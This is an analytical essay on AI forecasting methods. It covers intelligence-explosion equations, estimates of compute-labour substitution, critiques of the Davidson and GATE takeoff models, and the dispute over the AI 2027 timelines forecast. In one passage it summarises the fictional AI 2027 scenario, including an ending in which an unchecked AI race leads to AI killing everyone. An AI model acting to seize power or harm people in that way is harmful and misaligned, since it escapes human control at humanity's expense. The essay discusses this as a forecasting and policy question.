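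Philosophers still disagree about how much support agreement between models provides. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, points out that this agreement is a fact about "model land", while the claim to be confirmed is about the actual world. When a bathroom scale shows 70 kilograms, a person's weight explains the reading only if the scale works. Similarly, if several epidemic models predict that a measure will eradicate a disease, the measure's success could explain their agreement only if the models are good at detecting whether it would succeed.

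Lehtinen defends a smaller benefit. When modellers can derive a result without an assumption that had seemed necessary, they have more reason to think that the rest of the model produces it. Evidence for the rest of the model, or for another result that depends on it, then lends some support to this result too. Lehtinen expects the gain to be modest and accepts that the result could still come from a false assumption that all the models share.

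Suppose ten tabletop exercises with different players and umpires all end in a race between AI companies. That is good evidence that no particular umpire caused the race. But if all ten briefings left out regulators, we would learn very little from an eleventh exercise that also left them out, and could learn a lot by including one.

### Looking for policies that hold up

A government may have to choose a policy before anyone settles which assumptions are true. In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation argued that it makes sense to combine what is known into a single model and treat it as a stand-in for the real system if modellers can validate it. When they can't, he proposed exploratory modelling, which means running many models that are consistent with what they know and looking for conclusions that help with a decision. Each run shows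 what would happen if one set of guesses were correct.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND used this idea to develop a method of choosing policies called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, revise it to handle them, and run the simulations again. They don't need to agree beforehand on how likely each combination is.

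The two-lab game can illustrate such a comparison. Assume that both labs choose by coin flip when there is no policy. A government can afford one of two policies. It can place inspectors in one lab, which then always chooses "careful", or it can pay for emergency measures that let the world withstand one more "race" choice. The government doesn't know the threshold, or whether the lab without inspectors would keep flipping a coin or take advantage of the other lab's caution and race every turn. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case.

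| "Race" choices needed for disaster | Inspectors; other lab carries on | Inspectors; other lab always races | Emergency measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 66% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 100% | 34% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Four thresholds and two possible reactions make eight sets of assumptions, and inspection is the better policy in six of them. But in one of the other two, where the threshold is three and the other lab always races, inspection leaves the risk 66 points higher than emergency measures would. Emergency measures are never more than 22 points worse than inspection. Analysts call these shortfalls regret, and a government that wanted to limit its largest possible regret would choose emergency measures.

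In 2010, Lempert and David Groves described a real case involving the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term plan relied heavily on groundwater and recycled water. The analysts simulated the plan under many combinations of climate, demand and cost. It did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined, climate change reduced the water the region could import, and less rain soaked into the ground. Versions of the plan that saved more water early, or that let the agency watch conditions and add measures later, did badly in fewer of these futures. The agency could use this result without deciding which climate forecast to believe.

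The best policy can also shift within a single model. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) studies this in Sugarscape, an agent-based model whose agents gather and consume a resource to survive. If the agents need to consume more or start out poorer, a policy may no longer achieve the same survival rate or level of welfare, so the study tracks how the best settings change with these conditions. Even a test at 40 points took almost eleven and a half hours of computing. A tabletop exercise that takes an afternoon per run could not cover that many combinations.

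Robust decision making still depends on which combinations the analysts include. If the analysts in the two-lab example had not considered that the other lab might react, inspection would have looked better at every threshold, and more computing would not have corrected the mistake.

### Auditing the choices around a model

Some influential choices never appear as inputs, such as what question the model should address, whose interests count and how the results will reach the public. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed sensitivity auditing, a checklist of seven rules, to examine these choices as well as the inputs. Auditors look for mathematics that serves mainly to impress, unstated assumptions, and exaggerated or understated uncertainty in the inputs. They also ask whether the model addresses the right question. An auditor of the two-lab game might object that "disaster" covers everything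 from a failed product to human extinction, a problem that changing the threshold would not reveal.

Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, argue that sensitivity auditing can apply beyond computer models to any number that bears on policy, which would include the probabilities in a written scenario. Auditors have examined models of COVID-19, and *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adapts the approach to language models used for tasks such as screening job applicants. Steering vectors adjust a language model's internal activity, so an auditor can alter how the model represents a concept and measure how much its output changes.

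### Finding the disputed assumption does not settle it

These methods can show that a conclusion depends on an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. After a day of changing the rules, the designer of the two-lab game and the sceptic may agree that the result depends almost entirely on whether disaster takes three "race" choices or five. They could play another thousand games at each threshold without learning which is closer to reality. They would need evidence from outside the game, such as records of what happened when companies released AI systems after cutting their tests short, or a comparison of predictions with outcomes, like those epidemiologists can make after an epidemic.

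Changing the rules also won't test an assumption that nobody thinks to vary. For example, the designer and the sceptic might both assume that a lab knows when it is racing. If a lab can believe it is being careful when it isn't, both sets of rules are wrong in the same way, and switching between them won't reveal the error.

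## Equations in which AI speeds up AI research

AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If better AI speeds up AI research, each improvement helps bring about the next. Forecasters want to know whether this loop would speed up or slow down. They often write it as an equation, and for some of these equations a few lines of algebra give the answer without any simulation.

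*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stay the same. Any acceleration must then come from the AI's contribution to research.

The simplest version of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A measures how good AI is, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. If r is one, A grows by the same percentage every year. If r is below one, the percentage falls over time. If r is above one, the percentage rises, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. With r at 2, and both k and the starting value of A at 1, A doubles in six months, doubles again in three, and becomes infinite after a year. Forecasters don't expect this to happen literally, since the equation would stop describing reality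 some time before. But whether r is above one decides whether there is an explosion, so the argument is about what r depends on.

### When the loop explodes

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, break the loop into parts:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- A is the quality of the algorithms.
- θ (theta) scales the overall productivity of research.
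- φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. Above one, each further percentage improvement gets easier to find, and below one it gets harder.
- K is research compute, the computing power available for experiments.
- L is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and AI systems put into research.
- F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort.
- λ (lambda), which is at most one, reflects the cost of working in parallel. If λ is 0.8, doubling the research effort raises the speed of progress by only 74 per cent.

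AI enters the equations through L = H + A × K_inf/c, where H is human labour, K_inf is the compute available for running AI systems, and c is the compute needed for one copy of an AI that can replace a human researcher. Doubling A therefore doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

What those extra researchers can achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily labour and compute can replace each other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. The formula for F is

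F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly one, F becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal and there is one unit of each input, so that F is 1. Raising labour alone to 100 units increases F to about 30 if σ is 2, and to 10 if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, F rises only to 1.98, and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2, because the fixed supply of chips would limit research.

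This ceiling is why the condition for an explosion changes at one. The last column of the table applies the conditions to an example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no explosion |
| Exactly one | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Explosion only if γ is below 0.375 |
| Above one | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so an explosion |

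With these numbers, the model produces an explosion if the designer sets the elasticity to 1.1 but not if they set it to 0.9. The designer can work this out from the inequality without running the model. An explosion with σ below one would need φ above one, but then a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, so for them whether an explosion happens depends largely on σ.

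A simulation can still add something, because the conditions describe only where the loop ends up. If σ is 0.5 with equal weights and AI does nearly all the labour, the growth rate of A rises until L reaches 0.6 times K, then falls. If L starts at a hundredth of K, AI labour can grow sixtyfold before the acceleration ends. That period might still worry a government living through it, even though it isn't technically an explosion.

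### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used much more of it per employee. They got an estimate of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

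A second specification takes the relevant input to be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this specification, the same 27 observations give an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.8, the first estimate leads to an explosion and the second rules one out.

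The first specification relies on better data. But adding the size of the companies' training runs to the regression changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if the specification were correct. The two estimates reflect a disagreement about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and someone who thinks they can will favour the first.

The data behind both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. It also puts the same series on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the regression accounts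 for 98 per cent of the variation. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate of the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of one. The lower estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could still be one or slightly more. Using only the years from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Even someone who accepts the first specification can't be confident that the elasticity is above one.

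### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects to measuring AI progress with a single quantity. In a model that does so, enough copies of a weak AI can replace any researcher. By the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that AI gets out of a unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while the research waits for the tasks that only people can do (economists call this a Baumol effect). If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion requires both of these ratios to be above one:

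- efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input
- capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

σ is the elasticity between different research tasks, which Tadepalli assumes is below one. Measured in natural logarithms, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), so the efficiency returns, which are the ratio of the two, are 1.07. The capability returns are 3.45.

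Because all these figures are uncertain, Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

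Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The percentage depends heavily on how one combines the evidence, because the central value of the efficiency returns is close to one. The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on a study of what it costs to run AI models. Equal weights would lower that average to 0.79 and the efficiency returns to 0.92, so the central values would no longer produce an explosion.

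The ranking of the two limits is more robust. Both ratios include the growth of research input, so it cancels out when they are compared. If experiment compute counts as a research input, that growth could be 1.15 instead of 0.86. The efficiency returns would then fall to 0.80, which rules out an explosion, and the capability returns to about 2.6, but efficiency would still be the tighter limit by the same factor of about 3.2. Researchers can also use the ranking to decide what to measure next, which they can't do with a figure near 50 per cent.

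It can still fail if two inputs change together. Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, publishes for each model. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. On the central estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. On the lowest estimate, each doubling automates only 30 per cent and the capability returns fall to 1.37. Lowering σ from 0.61 to zero, the bottom of its range, cuts them to 1.35. Either change alone leaves the capability returns above the efficiency returns, but both together cut the capability returns to 0.53, half the efficiency returns, which a modeller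 who varied one input at a time would miss.

All 200,000 draws share some structural assumptions that affect both the 49 per cent and the ranking. The model uses compute only to run AI researchers, so the shortage of experiments that Whitfill and Wu worry about cannot occur. If experiments are the real bottleneck, it hardly matters which of the other two limits is tighter. The model also assumes that some tasks will always require humans. It counts an AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a more efficient AI, although the AI Futures Project's forecasts give such superhuman "research taste" a large role.

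### The time each round takes

All these equations raise A to a power, so any lasting acceleration makes A infinite at a finite date, where its curve has a vertical asymptote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the asymptote follows from the choice of a power. If dA/dt equals A × log(A), for example, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date.

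Ord's more practical point is that each round of improvement takes time, because developers have to design and train a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, so A can't become infinite however much each round adds. An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

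Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which digital researchers work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, but the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The model reaches its asymptote, where speed becomes infinite, after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, there would be no asymptote, but speed would eventually double every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. As Ord stresses, the argument counts against a literal singularity but not against dangerously fast progress.

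Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over part of the growth curve without assuming the shape of the whole curve. Suppose AI improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Under the standard equation, this looks like the approach to an asymptote, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be one. Weak returns in one period can also be followed by strong returns later.

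### An assumption inside Davidson's code

Larger models place the loop inside an economy, which makes their assumptions harder to find. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model in which investment pays for chips and research, which produce more capable AI that then takes over more of the work. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports the model's main forecast of about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

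A short equation can reproduce some of this behaviour, and the large model adds only the dates. One reader pointed out that the speed-up from software closely matches I′ = cI + f(I)I², where I is the AI's ability, c is a constant and f(I) is the share of AI research that AI does. As that share rises, the squared term dominates and growth becomes faster than exponential.

A critic found that assuming harder final tasks can make some of these dates earlier. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do all cognitive work would take 10^36 computer operations, and that 20 per cent of the work would take a ten-thousandth of that. The critic imagined someone who comes to believe that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute but keeps the same estimate for the first 20 per cent. With these numbers, the earliest tasks became easier in the model, so AI reached 6 per cent of tasks,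 the point at which investment in the model rises sharply, about two and a half years earlier.

The cause was that the program places every level of automation on a single curve that depends only on the two numbers the user enters. Stretching the curve above 20 per cent also stretches it below, so in the critic's example the compute needed for 5 per cent automation falls about twelvefold. The user cannot adjust the two parts separately. The critic rewrote the code so that the early levels depended only on the 20 per cent level. The early milestones then stayed where they were, and the time from 20 to 100 per cent rose from about 8.6 years to 11.

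Davidson defended the link in comments on a draft of the critique, arguing that if tasks above the 20 per cent level are close together in difficulty, the tasks below it probably are too. The critic accepted this as a drawback of the rewritten version, which removes the link. But the original curve didn't match Davidson's stated views either. Davidson expected the gap in compute between 1 and 20 per cent to be at least roughly as large as the gap between 20 and 100 per cent. At Davidson's best guesses, the code makes compute span a factor of a hundred across the whole range below 20 per cent and a factor of ten thousand across the range above it.

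The critic also disputed one of Davidson's general conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. The model gives this result when only the size of the gap changes. But whatever slows the takeoff in reality might also make it harder for AI to substitute for human researchers. When the critic changed two other settings along with the gap, a slower takeoff came with a later arrival.

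### What GATE leaves out

In *GATE* (2025), Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI describe a similar model that anyone can run on a website. Investment pays for compute, compute trains AI that automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* explains that the team expected the model to predict explosive growth, because AI workers can multiply much faster than human ones. The results still surprised them, and they came to think large accelerations in growth were more plausible than they had before. They could foresee the direction of the result from the model's structure, but not everything about it.

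According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE's structure also limits output by forcing tasks to be complements. In one example, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks raises total output only 2.25-fold, because the other two-thirds limit the total. A user can make this bottleneck milder or more severe but can't turn the tasks into substitutes.

Epoch AI published a review by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had spent about three hours on the GATE paper and skimmed parts of it. Greenblatt thought GATE modeled how money moves from automation into chip factories better than earlier models did, but was unsure how it handled the hardest questions, such as whether AI becomes a better researcher as developers train it with more compute, or whether AI could greatly speed up the building of factories. Greenblatt called its assumptions on these points "fatal" and effectively the same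 as ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation, and Greenblatt suspected that no choice of parameters would close the gap.

In another review, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for taking bottlenecks seriously but objected that it uses a single constant to describe how people and AI complement each other. An AI that starts out helping experienced workers may later replace or supervise them, and Golub thought this could change the model's predictions. Golub considered writing the equations down valuable because it gives people "a starting point to argue about".

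Epoch AI concedes part of Greenblatt's objection in its documentation. It describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, separate from its own expectations, and warns that the model will probably predict poorly near and after full automation. For example, no more compute goes to training in the model once AI can do every human task, although in reality AI might go on to learn valuable tasks that no person can do. These caveats don't address the worry that superhuman research would speed up progress well before full automation.

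### Which inputs researchers now measure

One of GATE's most important parameters is the compute needed to train AI that can do every task. The default, 10^36.5 operations, comes from a 2020 estimate based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the stated range is 10^33 to 10^41. Tadepalli avoids this number by using rates of change that researchers can observe.

According to METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days. Anthropic has divided its own research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Other researchers could use these ratings in place of Tadepalli's indirect estimate of capability, but Anthropic has published only the totals. A June 2026 piece in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* proposes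 another way to track the automation of AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times as well.

The growth of the time horizon is the best-measured input, but it matters least in Tadepalli's analysis, where knowing it exactly would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most, and estimates of it range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The highest estimate comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This estimate comes closest to measuring the quantity the model uses, but it relies on a small set of openly available AI models between April 2024 and November 2025.

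Nobody has estimated the elasticity between research tasks. Tadepalli takes the central value of 0.61 from GATE, whose designers derived it from studies of the whole economy. This elasticity accounts for only 2 per cent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's draws, but none of the draws sets it above 0.83.

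## The AI 2027 scenario and the forecasts behind it

The feedback loop in these equations also drives the plot of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research, to stay ahead of its American competitors and a Chinese company called DeepCent. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has one ending in which the race continues and AI kills everyone, and another in which the developers slow down and people survive.

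The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but March 2027 was not their median date. When they published, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030. The most likely year can come well before the median if the later possibilities are spread over decades.

The timelines forecast that accompanied the scenario covers only its first big step, the arrival of the superhuman coder. The simpler of the forecast's two models has attracted most of the criticism, and a reader can reproduce its main behaviour with a pocket calculator.

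### How the model reaches a date

The simpler model extends METR's time horizon, but uses the length of task that an AI system completes successfully 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the two main forecasters, worked in four steps.

1. They took a starting horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months.
2. They chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time and Lifland ten years.
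3. They added up the time that the necessary doublings would take, plus a few months to make the system cheap and fast.
4. They shortened the result, because AI would increasingly help with the research. In Lifland's version, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once the superhuman coder exists.

The program repeats this many times with values drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges.

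The third step depends on the shape of the growth. Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half (about 250 working hours) takes ten doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, the growth is exponential and the ten doublings take 45 months. The forecasters gave this case a probability of a little under half, and gave about the same to "superexponential" growth, which means growth faster than exponential. In their version, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65, so ten doublings take 29 months.

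After twenty doublings, at 39.5 months, the horizon is about 130 working years. The fortieth doubling takes just over two days. However many doublings one adds, the total never exceeds

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

and at that point the horizon is infinite. This is the kind of asymptote that Ord describes. The forecasters didn't need the curve to be right that far out, because they stop using it when the horizon reaches their threshold. But the approaching infinity affects the dates well before then. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, yet the shrinking doublings reach it less than eight months later. With steady doublings the gap would be more than two years.

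### An early date from almost any starting point

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent by which each successive doubling time shrinks, not on the starting horizon. If AI systems could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, they would need about 36 more doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold, but under the superexponential rule these would delay the superhuman coder by only 15 months.

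A Reddit user had tried this in the published code. With a starting point of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. The late median shows that the criticism doesn't apply to the whole forecast, since the runs with steady doublings respond to the starting point as expected. The criticism is correct for the superexponential runs, which supply most of the early dates.

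The 10 per cent figure matters much more. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, the asymptote would come after 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would come after 30. The original program used 10 per cent in every superexponential run, so the spread of its results did not reflect uncertainty about that figure. Lifland added a range in a later version.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was between 3 and 30 per cent. Once this speed-up was included, the superexponential curve missed METR's historical measurements badly.

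The most widely applicable criticism is that the data can settle very little. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. Yet by 2030 one curve reaches an infinite horizon, while the other reaches a horizon of a few months. In a further exercise, titotal produced six curves, each with a plausible explanation for the points it missed, but endorsed none of them. Five gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to 2035, and the sixth never reached one.

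The forecasters preferred their second model, which was meant to start from AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to those scores, but in the code each forecaster had typed in the date when AI would match the best humans on the test. Neither forecaster's range of dates matched the range from the curve.

### What the forecasters conceded and what they defended

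*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. It agrees that many curves fit the data, and that the RE-Bench part had little purpose and stayed in mainly because the team was short of time. It traces the poor match with the past to a bug in the fourth step. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program set the speed-up at the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above one (0.1 and 7.5) and then add one back, which gives 1.87. This correction alone made the median nine months later. Together, the corrections produced the shift to November 2029 described earlier and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

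With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matches the past well, and the exponential curve does worse than before. The team admits the good match was partly luck, because nobody had tested it before publication.

The reply rejects the nanosecond argument. It ties the doubling time to how capable the AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By the 10 per cent rule, the doubling just before 15 minutes took 5 months, the one before that took about 5.6, and earlier ones took longer still. A system that started at 15 nanoseconds would then need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer because the absurd result came from changing only one of two linked inputs. But it makes the forecast depend even more on the rule, so the rule needs to be well justified.

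There are two reasons to expect AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, to grow faster than exponentially. First, METR's researchers point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at any length, has an infinite horizon by definition. If developers ever build such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, but this argument can't show when that growth begins, and the forecast depends on the timing. Second, long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project should find a two-year project only slightly harder. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

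Lifland checked the 10 per cent figure against intuition by estimating how hard various jumps would be without looking at what the answers implied. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks implied that each doubling should take 7 per cent less time, while comparing weeks with years implied 30 per cent. Lifland concluded that the published rule was probably too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones, but kept it, with a median of 8 per cent, for lack of a better rule that was equally simple. The number that most influences the early dates therefore comes from one person's untested sense of how projects go, though deriving it this way isn't circular.

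The team defends publishing such a model by arguing that people have to act on some view of the future anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how long legal careers will last, even if they refuse to name a probability. The team thinks intuition with a flawed model is better than intuition alone, and that an explicit model at least lets critics find the flaws. The episode supports the last point, because titotal probably couldn't have found the nine-month bug without an explicit model to examine. titotal's main worry was that readers might see the graphs and mistake the forecast for established research.

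The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, called the critique excellent in substance and agreed that the model broke at low starting values and understated its uncertainty. Zvi objected to judging an AI forecast by the standards of physics, since nobody had offered a better forecast, and thought the criticisms affected the dates but not the main ideas. The economist Tyler Cowen saw the affair as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. Zvi answered that titotal's critique was the review. It was more thorough than any the model had received before, since the forecasters said that almost none of the people who commented on drafts of the scenario had looked at the timelines write-up.

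The model includes two separate reasons for acceleration: each doubling takes less time than the last, and AI helps with research. It applies the second even to the runs labelled exponential. Zvi also asked whether this counts the same effect twice, since some of the recent speed-up in METR's data may already have come from AI helping researchers. Neither side settled the question.

### Whether the beliefs came from the model

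In an online discussion of the critique, someone involved in the project gave a different defence. They said the curve-fitting had probably shaped the beliefs of almost no one on the team, and compared it to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post, done to check that an idea isn't crazy. On this account, refuting the model does little to weaken the scenario, because the scenario was never based on it.

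One of the authors replied that this undersold the models. The team had worked on the story and the supporting research in parallel for months. It first chose 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median, which came from general arguments and a crude early version of the second model. Later modelling helped to move his median to 2028, but the team kept the story's dates to avoid a long rewrite. It would have changed them if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The story used the forecast of computing power directly. The timelines model had received perhaps 5 per cent as much effort as the scenario.

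Passing a check that could have failed is some evidence, but how much depends on how likely it was to fail. Suppose that forecasters who expect AI in 2027 would build a model that agrees with them nine times out of ten if they are right and, because they choose the inputs, seven times out of ten if they are wrong. A reader who gave the forecast a 20 per cent chance of being right should then move to 24 per cent if the model agrees, but to about 8 per cent if it disagrees.

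When the group finished its next model in December 2025, Kokotajlo noticed that it gave later dates than intuition suggested, and he mostly adopted the model's dates.

### Later by five years, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project's new version, the AI Futures Model, still extrapolates METR's time horizon up to an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. It then models the automation of research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the 2025 model had. With every input set to its median and superexponential growth assumed in both versions, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group broke this five-year delay down roughly as follows.

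| Change | Delay | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years | Mostly structure, partly the bug |
| Experiments now need computing power | 1 year | Structure |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | New projections of inputs |
| Revised parameters, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year | About 0.6 years from new measurements, the rest from judgement |

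New measurements of AI therefore account for about an eighth of the change. Much of the rest came from an assumption the forecasters didn't know they were making. In every run, the old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

The 2026 revisions went the other way. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the reasons were based on data. METR had revised its test and measured new models, and the forecasters cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Another reason was closer to judgement, as Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon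 required for an automated coder from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that change brings the forecast forward by about six months.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead concede that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They add two other ways to set the threshold. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a regular rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

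The uncertainty is now mainly about the start of the curve rather than its end. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds only three and a half months. But Kokotajlo's evidence about the current uplift ranges from 1.04, the low end of a METR study, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The same calculation gives 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4.

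Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. This is a weak form of agreement between models, because the same person guessed the inputs for all three and all three feed into the same larger model. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers. They also state that the dates are conditional on development going as fast as the technology allows and no government slowing it down.

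### Writing a policy out month by month

The story itself needs a different assessment, since no program generated it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for governing advanced AI prove inadequate when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The attempt shows where a proposal is weak, so its supporters can improve it.

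Suppose a law requires six months of safety testing before a company releases a powerful system. An author who writes this out as a scenario has to say what the company does in the first month of testing, and may realise that it will already be using the system for its own research. In *AI 2027*, the leading company keeps its best models to itself so it can use them this way. By the sixth month, the company testing its system may have built a successor, and the law would have delayed customers' access without slowing the AI race. The author could then extend the law to internal use, but would have to decide who inspects the company and what happens if a foreign rival doesn't stop. The group used this method of writing out a policy's consequences for a scenario of its own preferred policy, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published in July 2026.

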